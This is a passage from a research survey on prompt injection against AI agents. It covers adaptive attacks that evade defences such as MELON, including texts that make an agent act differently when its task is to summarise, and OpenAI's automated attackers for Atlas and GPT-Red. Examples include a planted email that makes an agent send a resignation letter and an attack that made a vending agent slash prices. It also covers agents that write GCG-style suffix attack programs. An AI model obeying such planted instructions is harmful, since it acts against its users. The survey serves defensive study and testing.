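MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request cannot be the cause, so MELON attributes the action to something in the retrieved text. This works as long as the planted text has the same effect in both runs.

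On Llama, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded in 76% of cases, because some texts happened to work only when the real request was present. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking program details of how MELON works, it soon wrote texts that told the agent to behave differently if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the design had already been published.

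Across all the defences, the search used encodings, other languages, odd formats and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet. By the standard of the Oak Ridge predictions, the attacks showed how much of a known vulnerability remained open but did not reveal a new kind of vulnerability.

### People against the search program

The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote planted texts for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's actions as it read them. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Contestants eventually beat every challenge.

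Contestants together solved all 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search program, while the program solved 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, since a scenario counted as solved if any of them solved it, while the program ran only once. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two solved fewer than the program. The contest is good evidence that a large crowd finds attacks that one search misses, but weak evidence that a typical expert does.

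The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret, because it depends heavily on who took part in which challenge. Contestants differed greatly in skill, and some sent the same text repeatedly. On one Slack task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting, though Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

### Adaptation or repetition

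Part of the jump from 2% to 96% comes from a change in what the tester counts. Let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if text $a$ works in case $i$ and 0 if it does not. A static test with one fixed text $a_0$ measures the first of these quantities, and the search measures the second:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(a_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a \in T_i} s_i(a),$$

where $T_i$ is the set of up to 800 texts that the search tried in case $i$. The second would usually be higher even if the search learned nothing from its failures, simply because it allows more tries.

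NIST's January 2025 test avoids this problem because its AI centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did not run a fresh search for every case. The rise from 11% to 81% therefore compares one prepared attack with another. The study is smaller and covers a single model, but it is the cleaner evidence that a text written for a particular model can be far stronger than a generic one.

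CAISI also fixed faults in AgentDojo and gave the attacker more damaging goals, such as making the agent run a program from an unknown website or send out all of a user's cloud files. The agent often complied with these too. Success rates varied widely between goals, and running the malicious program was both one of the most dangerous goals and among the more successful, which an average over all goals would conceal.

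Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated repetition from learning more directly. Their benchmark, listed at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The defending model starts afresh each time, while the attacker remembers what it tried and how the defender replied. In a side experiment on three scenarios, some attackers lost that memory but kept their 15 tries. They won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36, so the gain here came from using the replies.

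In the main experiment, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both roles, the results were:

| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These rates are far below those in the retest of the twelve defences, but this does not show that newer models are safer. The attackers had 15 rounds instead of 800 queries, the success rate was still rising at the last round, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack. The scenarios also differ, because the defending model only writes an answer and has no tools to misuse.

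Like CAISI, Jain and colleagues found that averages hide large differences. In the first of two scenarios repeated on a larger scale, Claude revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In the second, the attacker invented an authority that had supposedly approved a weak research paper. This worked against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never against Claude. A company that picks a model by its overall score could therefore pick the wrong one for its own use.

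An attack that worked once may also fail on the occasion when the attacker needs it. Jain and colleagues took 62 successful sequences of texts and replayed each sequence three times against the model it had beaten, and 67% of the replays worked. Against the other two models, 12% worked.

### Budgets, comparisons and unskilled attackers

The results for the twelve defences do not form a ranking, because Nasr and colleagues used four benchmarks, chose different attacks for different defences, and measured task accuracy instead of attack success for Data Sentinel. The eight AgentDojo defences are easier to compare because they faced the same search on the same models, but their order still changes with the model. Spotlighting was among the weakest defences on Gemini and the strongest on GPT-5 Mini. These differences make it hard to say which defence is best, but they have little bearing on whether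 the original claims of near-zero attack success hold up.

The searches that succeeded mostly needed far fewer than the 800 queries allowed, a budget that critics can also call generous. On Gemini, the median successful search took 14 queries with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians leave out the searches that failed, so they understate how many queries the harder cases need, though most cases on Gemini were not hard.

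Letting the attacker see how the target responds is a more serious concession than allowing many queries. The search had access to what the agent did after each attempt and, with detectors, to their confidence as well. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually gets no feedback. They can buy the same product and practise on their own copy, as Wallace and colleagues did with translators, and CAISI's attacks carried over from one simulated workplace to three others. The low transfer rate that Jain and colleagues measured suggests that practising on the wrong model would help much less. Whether a defence should have to withstand an attacker with unlimited resources is a separate question about what "secure" ought to mean.

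Nasr and colleagues accept that a partial defence can be worth having, and they call detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Some of their results support this. PIGuard and MELON reduced the fixed message's success rate on Gemini from 30% to zero, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard and about a fifth fewer with MELON.

A simpler partial defence did reasonably well against a moderately skilled attacker. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, an attacker with 15 rounds succeeded in 70 of 270 contests, down from 110. Successes that relied on invented authority fell from 23 to none, but the number of leaked passwords stayed at 18. The paragraph helped against attacks that contradicted earlier text, but a request for a password need not contradict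 anything.

The choice of defences also limits how far the retest applies. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would necessarily fail in most of the chosen cases. Debenedetti and colleagues had tried a simple design of this kind, in which the agent first picks the tools it will need and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails then cannot send one. This design cut the success rate of their own attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but it cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, as in 17% of the test cases.

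## OpenAI's automated attacker for the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent

Nasr and colleagues broke defences that other developers had already published. A company can run the same kind of search on its own product and fix the weaknesses before anyone else finds them. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025. In agent mode, which OpenAI first previewed to paying subscribers, ChatGPT looked at web pages and clicked and typed in the user's browser.

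Outsiders were attacking Atlas within days of its launch. Fortune (2025) described a demonstration in which buttons on a web page contained a hidden copy command. If the agent clicked one, it would replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, and a user who later pasted the link could land on a phishing site. On 22 December, two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update for the agent in response to a new class of prompt injections that the company's own automated attacker had found.

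### Practice in a simulator

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the browser agent. From OpenAI's description, one round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker works towards a harmful goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transfer.
2. In the middle of its reasoning, it writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
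3. The simulator runs the agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection in light of the record and tries again, several times over.
5. It commits to a final version. If that version succeeds, training makes the attacker more likely to work the same way in future.

The record in step 3 is much more useful than a verdict of success or failure. If the agent reads a planted email and carries on with its proper task, the verdict is that the attack failed, whatever the reason. The agent's reasoning might show that it mistook the email for an advertisement, noticed that the request had not come from the user, or nearly complied before deciding to ask for confirmation. Each reason calls for a different revision to the attack.

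OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning. Users can't see it, so an outside attacker has to guess at it from what the agent does. OpenAI expects this advantage to help its attacker stay ahead of outsiders, along with access to the model's parameters, knowledge of the defences and a great deal of computing power. This is plausible because the attackers that Jain and colleagues tested did much better when they could remember the defender's replies. But those attackers remembered visible replies, not hidden reasoning, and OpenAI has not published a comparison of its attacker with and without access to the reasoning.

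Reinforcement learning suits this job because a harmful task may take many steps, and the attack's success or failure is clear only at the end. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers made a model print a certain phrase or misuse one tool once, while its own can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

OpenAI illustrated this with one exploit the attacker found. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent comes across the email while working on the task. It treats the email's instructions as genuine and, instead of writing the out-of-office reply, writes a letter of resignation and sends it to the user's chief executive.

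The user did nothing careless, and the agent had a good reason to be in the inbox. Removing tools the task did not need might not have helped, because both the task and the attack involve email.

### From a new attack to a new model

When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI starts what it calls a rapid response loop. It trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore them and finish the user's task. It also studies records of successful attacks for weaknesses in the monitoring, the model's safety instructions, or the surrounding software. If outsiders attack users with a method new to OpenAI, its staff can imitate the method and put it through the same loop. By the time of the December post, every Atlas user had a model produced by this process.

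OpenAI says that the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This would be a stronger result than that of Nasr and colleagues, who noticed no new strategies in their attacks. However, OpenAI described only one exploit and did not explain the new strategies in enough detail for anyone to compare them with earlier work. The post also gives no success rates before and after the update, no number of attempts and no test of the new model against a fresh attacker, so readers cannot tell how much harder the repair made Atlas to hijack.

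OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, thought this admission raised the question of whether agents can ever work safely on the open web. OpenAI aims to make attacks more difficult and more expensive, so its idea of security includes how quickly it fixes weaknesses. It also advised users to stay logged out of sites where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions.

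The software around the model can have its own weaknesses. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts connections to outside services and turns off or limits features such as web browsing, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research got around Lockdown Mode through pop-up windows, which could escape the sealed area where ChatGPT displays previews of web code. OpenAI fixed this flaw on its servers, since training the model on more injections would not have fixed it.

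Outsiders also kept finding attacks on the browser. In June 2026, six months after the update, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers. This is compatible with OpenAI's more modest claim, since attacks can become rarer without disappearing. Without success rates over time, it is impossible to tell whether attacks became rarer.

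Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that Atlas's functions were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* describes their move to a Chrome extension with about 7 million users. The extension lets ChatGPT fill in forms and send messages in the user's tabs, including on sites such as Gmail where the user has signed in. An agent with access to private accounts therefore still reads pages that strangers wrote.

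### When a larger haul gives a weaker defence

OpenAI's loop assumes that finding more attacks and training on them makes the agent safer. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tests this assumption. It cites OpenAI's work on Atlas as an example of the practice, but its experiments use much smaller models.

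Two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, train a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. Each tool attacked the same agents on 560 practice tasks. Against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

He and colleagues then retrained the agent on each collection. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In the other, the agent learned to imitate what it had done when no attack was present. They tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. One used fixed texts, and the other two searched for a working injection with about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks the most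 successful of the three attacks hijacked. Its last column is for PIPETTE's own attack tool, which rewards new techniques.

| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
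| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 4 of 40 (10.0%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls this a small test. In three of the rows, the first two columns differ by only one or two tasks. Only the top row has a large gap, of eight tasks, and chance would produce a gap that size about one time in ten if the two agents were equally easy to hijack.

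Training results can also vary widely between runs. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tested a different method of automated attack, found that changing only the random starting point could change the outcome eightfold. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks also completed more ordinary tasks (60.8%) than the one trained on RL-Hammer's (54.6%), so some of its extra hijackings may have happened because it was more likely to act at all.

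The 40 tasks were not typical either, because He and colleagues picked ones on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B. They did this because making 250 attempts on every task would have required too many resources. The percentages therefore come from tasks already known to be vulnerable, and would probably be lower across all of AgentDojo. The results show that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but they are too limited to show that it usually gives a worse one.

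### Thousands of copies of a few techniques

He and colleagues think much of the larger collection was repetition. An attack tool that is rewarded for each success gains nothing by finding a second technique once it has one that works. It might discover that it can persuade agents the user's task is already finished, and then use the same claim on hundreds of tasks with different names and account numbers. An agent trained on the results learns to resist that claim and little else.

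Both tools have features meant to prevent this, but those features act on the wording of attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could meet its variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages less predictable word choices, but does so less once its attacks start to succeed.

To count techniques and not wordings, He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details of the task. A second program turned each explanation into a list of numbers $x$. They then looked for a set of 32 basic techniques, $d_1, \dots, d_{32}$, from which a few at a time could reproduce any of the explanations. For a new attack, the program finds the weights $\gamma_k$ that minimise

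$$\frac{1}{2}\left\| x - \sum_{k=1}^{32} \gamma_k d_k \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{32} |\gamma_k|.$$

The first term is the part of the explanation that the known techniques fail to reproduce, and the second penalizes using many of them at once. Another language model reads descriptions of the techniques with the largest weights and grades how fully they account for the new attack, giving a score $E$ between 0 (an unfamiliar technique) and 1 (a familiar one).

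If a tool keeps discovering techniques, its collection should account for a growing share of the attacks that other people have written. On a set of such attacks, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and the outside attacks all came from one family. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

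A contest run by the cloud company Lambda and the University of California, Berkeley, provides a little independent support. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* sorted 1,433 winning attacks and found that a meaningful share had the same structure in unrelated settings. For example, an invented approval got a false expense claim past one agent, and text that worked in much the same way inflated an industrial order.

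### Paying the attacker for new techniques

PIPETTE's remedy is to give its attack tool an additional reward for novelty,

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it does not. A working attack that known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra, and one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. Multiplying by $s$ stops the tool from collecting the reward with strange texts that fool nobody. Every 25 training steps, the program adds newly found techniques to its list and keeps the old ones. Otherwise the tool could return to an old technique after a while and have it count as new.

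PIPETTE's collection reached a score of about 0.60 on the outside attacks for Qwen3-4B, and retraining on it gave the lowest number of hijacked tasks in every row of the table. But it was also the largest collection, with 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, so its advantage may come partly from its size. A cleaner experiment would retrain on equally large samples from all three collections.

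Varied training tasks may matter as well as varied techniques. *PISmith* (2026) reports that more varied training tasks raised the tool's average first-attempt success rate from 87% to 99% against a version of Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence by Chen and colleagues. That result measures the attacker's strength and doesn't show whether an agent trained on the attacks would be safer.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent is trained, because agents retrained in the usual ways tend to block attacks by abandoning the user's task whenever a document looks suspicious. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. PIPETTE instead trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the last thing it read contained instructions and whether the action serves the user's request.

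It then gives feedback on each word or piece of a word, $y$, that the agent writes. During training the developer knows which text is the injection, so the program can compare how likely the agent would be to write $y$ if told to ignore the injection ($z^+$) and if told to obey it ($z^-$):

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid H, z^{+})}{\pi(y \mid H, z^{-})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's probability and $H$ is everything it has read and written so far. The value is positive when a step moves towards the user's task and negative when it moves towards the attacker's, so the agent can learn where it went wrong in a long job. With this feedback and the two checks, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.9% before any retraining.

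The complete system held up well against the two search-based attacks on the same 40 tasks. The stronger attack hijacked an agent running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of the tasks before the retraining and 10% after it. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%, compared with 30% under SecOPD, another trained defence.

A harder test was available. The attacking model was small, and its instructions included nothing about how PIPETTE works, although He and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker would know this. Such details had helped Nasr and colleagues beat MELON. PIPETTE also goes through only one round of attack and retraining, so it cannot find weaknesses that the retraining creates.

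### GPT-Red

OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, goes through many such rounds. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) aim, among other things, for an attacker that does not settle into one style, and they warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to it. They therefore use self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defending models that learn at the same time. GPT-Red can alter one search result, email or file, and can test versions on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack works and breaks no rules about what an outsider could change, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Once the defenders have learned to resist a technique, it no longer earns GPT-Red a reward. This encourages variety, though less directly than PIPETTE's reward for novelty does.

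OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that in tests against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that lead comes from being able to query the defender. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so its training also helped.

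One case study weakens the argument that insiders have the advantage. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red could see from the copy which tools the agent used. The resulting attack worked on the real machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An outsider who could build a good enough copy might have done the same.

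An early version of GPT-Red also found what OpenAI calls a new class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's reasoning. OpenAI did publish before-and-after figures for this class. The attacks' success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The technique may well be new, but it exploits the same vulnerability that Greshake and colleagues described.

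### What the published success rates count

The best-known figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is its 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The attacks on Atlas were indirect, because they came from web pages and emails. For indirect attacks, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. These rates come from a 3 August 2026 update to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model.

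In Anthropic's figures, an attacker's success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Superalign reproduces results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested with an automated attacker called Shade. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview card, covers a benchmark of 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan.

| Model and setting | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Attack success rate |
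|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | Shade | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | Shade | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | Shade | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code with restricted tools | Shade | 200 | 0% |
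| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same | Gray Swan's benchmark | 100 | Near zero |

An average per attempt leaves open how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Let $\bar{p}$ be the average, and suppose the attacker tries each case $k$ times without learning anything between tries. The share of cases in which at least one try works then lies between

$$\bar{p} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - (1 - \bar{p})^k.$$

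The lower value applies if attacks always work in a few cases and never in the rest, and the upper value applies if every case is equally vulnerable. With 100 tries, the range is 3.77% to about 98% for Sol's 3.77%, and 0.05% to about 5% for the 0.05%. An attacker who learns from failures could exceed the upper value.

The 0.05% figure is also limited because GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The figure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist this attacker, but weaker evidence that it would resist a new attacker trained against it. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models, which would test that.

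In September 2026 OpenAI said that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to a user's own prompts may not carry over to instructions planted in a web page, as the gap between 0.05% and 3.77% suggests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caution is about tests of the model's own conduct, but it applies equally to tests of prompt injection.

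### Defences that keep learning after release

OpenAI has to train and release a new model before users benefit from what its attacker has found. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns from attacks while in use, without changing the model's parameters. After each task, a language model checks the record of the agent's actions for harm. If it finds any, the system writes a general rule about what to check for and how to respond, and files it with related rules. Before the next task, the system retrieves up to three relevant rules, along with the broader rules they fall under, and adds them to the agent's instructions.

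On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of targeted injections against the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model from 49.0% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. These attacks were fixed, which suits the method, because a rule written after one failure should catch the same trick if it is reused. Le and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that adapt to the defence, using a separate benchmark. The more successful of two such attacks worked 98% of the time on the undefended DeepSeek model and 17.8% of the time with the defence, which is a large improvement but still far from the near-zero rate for fixed attacks.

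The system learns only from attacks that the judge recognises, and in these experiments the judge and the agent used the same underlying model. The same text could fool both, a risk that Debenedetti and colleagues avoided in AgentDojo, and the system would then write no rule. Attackers can also target the memory itself, because it grows from what the agent encounters. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted experiences compromised self-improving agents across several sessions, so an attack could still affect the agent's behaviour on a later day.

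## AI agents that write new attack algorithms

In the cases so far, people designed the procedure that generated the attacks, even when a language model wrote the attack texts. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided how the Atlas attacker would learn from its failures. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave that design work to AI agents, which wrote programs that search for attack texts, tested them, and rewrote them. One target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger of the two Llama models that Meta-SecAlign's developers had trained to ignore planted instructions. The agents' best program made it print the attacker's chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier program succeeded in 82%, even after tuning.

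### The search that the agents improved

Most of the earlier programs are related to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a way to jailbreak chatbots. GCG adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request and keeps changing the suffix until a chosen output becomes likely. Zou and colleagues chose the opening words of a compliant answer as that output, because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

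Let $x$ be the suffix, $c(x)$ the whole input that contains it, and $t_1, \dots, t_T$ the tokens of the chosen output. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, GCG minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\left(t_i \mid c(x), t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\right).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the chosen output, and it rises as that output becomes less likely. If the output has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0.

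With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change a single token, far too many to try at every step. GCG narrows them down:

1. It uses the gradient to estimate, for each position, which tokens would lower the loss most, and keeps the best 256.
2. It picks 512 of these replacements at random and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
3. It makes the replacement with the lowest loss and starts again.

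Wallace and colleagues used a similar estimate against machine translation systems. AutoPrompt, an older program, also used one, but it chose a single position in advance at each step, while GCG considers all positions. With the same number of candidates per step, this small change helped raise the share of cases in which an open model produced the exact target from 25% to 88%. Since minor changes to a search program can have large effects, improving one is a suitable task for an agent that can try many changes.

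### How the agent works

The method follows autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies a training program and keeps what works. Panfilov and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They gave it a library of 33 published attack methods with their results, and told it to beat them. In each cycle, the agent

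1. reads the earlier results and the code behind them;
2. proposes a variant and writes it as a Python program;
3. runs the program with a fixed amount of computing and a fixed suffix length;
4. inspects the loss, records what to try next, and repeats.

In the main experiment, the program had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. A random target has no meaning to exploit, so a lower loss should reflect a better search. The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B and moving to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B when progress stalled.

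For comparison, the team ran Optuna, a standard tuning program, which tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 earlier methods. Claude's sixth version had a lower loss than the best of these, and its 82nd version reduced the loss about tenfold. Optuna's later gains did not carry over to new targets, but Claude's did.

### From random tokens to prompt injection

The team then used the best programs on Meta-SecAlign, which had not been used to develop them. Each test case paired a harmless user request with a document in the part of the input reserved for untrusted text. The document ended with a plain instruction to print the word "Hacked", followed by a 20-token suffix. The programs had full access to Meta-SecAlign's parameters and searched for a new suffix for each case, so only the search method carried over from unrelated models.

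On the 70B model, the best programs written by Claude and by Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 100% of cases, and the best by GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92%. On the 8B model, Kimi's program succeeded in 92% of cases and Claude's in 84%. The same kind of loop also produced programs that got past a safety filter much more often than earlier programs did.

The gap between 82% and 100% is nine cases out of 50, too many to put down to chance. But its size depends on which older methods are used for comparison. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Research*, reports that the paper's first version, from March 2026, put the best existing method at 56%. Comparing against tuned versions of the older methods, as the revised paper does, leaves less than half of the original gap.

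The computing budget matters too. By the paper's estimate, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 200 = 2.8 \times 10^{13}$$

operations to read a 200-token text. The budget of $10^{18}$ operations per suffix would pay for about 36,000 readings, ignoring savings from caching, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. The result shows which programs work best on a tight budget, and some of the older ones might catch up on a larger one.

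The search by Nasr and colleagues had already beaten Meta-SecAlign. Many of the new suffixes exploited the same weakness, since they contained readable fragments of an ordinary injection, such as a request to answer with the chosen word. The gradient attack's success is more surprising, because such attacks have a poor record on text. Some of the apparent resistance to them was due to weak attack programs.

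Two details may make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The team attacked a compressed copy of the 70B model, with its parameters rounded to four bits each, which could have weakened its training. They also gave the model the suffixes as token numbers. A real attacker has to plant text, which the model may split into different tokens, and the suffix may then stop working.

### What the agents contributed

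Claude's best programs combined two published ideas. ADC, from 2024, puts an adjustable blend of tokens in each position and gradually forces the blend towards a single token. LSGM gives some paths through the network more weight than others when computing the gradient. On new random targets for Qwen, untuned ADC had a loss of 8.62, the best untuned method with LSGM had 4.05, and Claude's combination had 0.27 after dozens of rounds of tuning.

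Kimi arrived at the same combination in a separate run. Its version differed in little more than three settings. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that both agents settled on a good solution that was easy to reach from the library, and that better ones might lie further from it.

The agents had few new ideas, and most were ways to make progress again when the loss stopped falling, such as replacing some tokens at random. In the random-target run, the best version with random replacement reached a loss of 0.37 on the development targets, compared with 0.12 for the best recombination of existing methods, so the new idea did not produce the best result.

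The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods and their results. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. The programs average the loss over the target's tokens, so 2.12 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% per token and 0.12 to about 89%. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

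The improvement was also uneven across models. This table gives the average loss on new random targets, where lower is better for the attacker:

| Model under attack | GCG | Best earlier method on average, tuned | Claude's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in development) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
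| Llama-3-8B (not used in development) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The new programs outperform all earlier ones on average, but not on every model. On Llama-2-7B, Claude's program did worse than plain GCG, although Claude had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the untuned ADC, with a loss of 0.27, beat every program the agents wrote.

Panfilov and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what such agents can do, partly because their set-up let an agent learn only from complete runs. Later evidence from a different field supports them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its researchers used a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. The attacks exploit mathematical flaws in the algorithms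 themselves, but neither affects systems in use. The account comes from the company that sells the model.

### An earlier benchmark for automated attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) came a year before *Claudini* and tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the classifier gets them wrong. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original level.

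The best agent on the real code ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or just over 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the defences in real code. The exercises use the same kinds of defence in cleaner code, so the difference came largely from the real code being messier.

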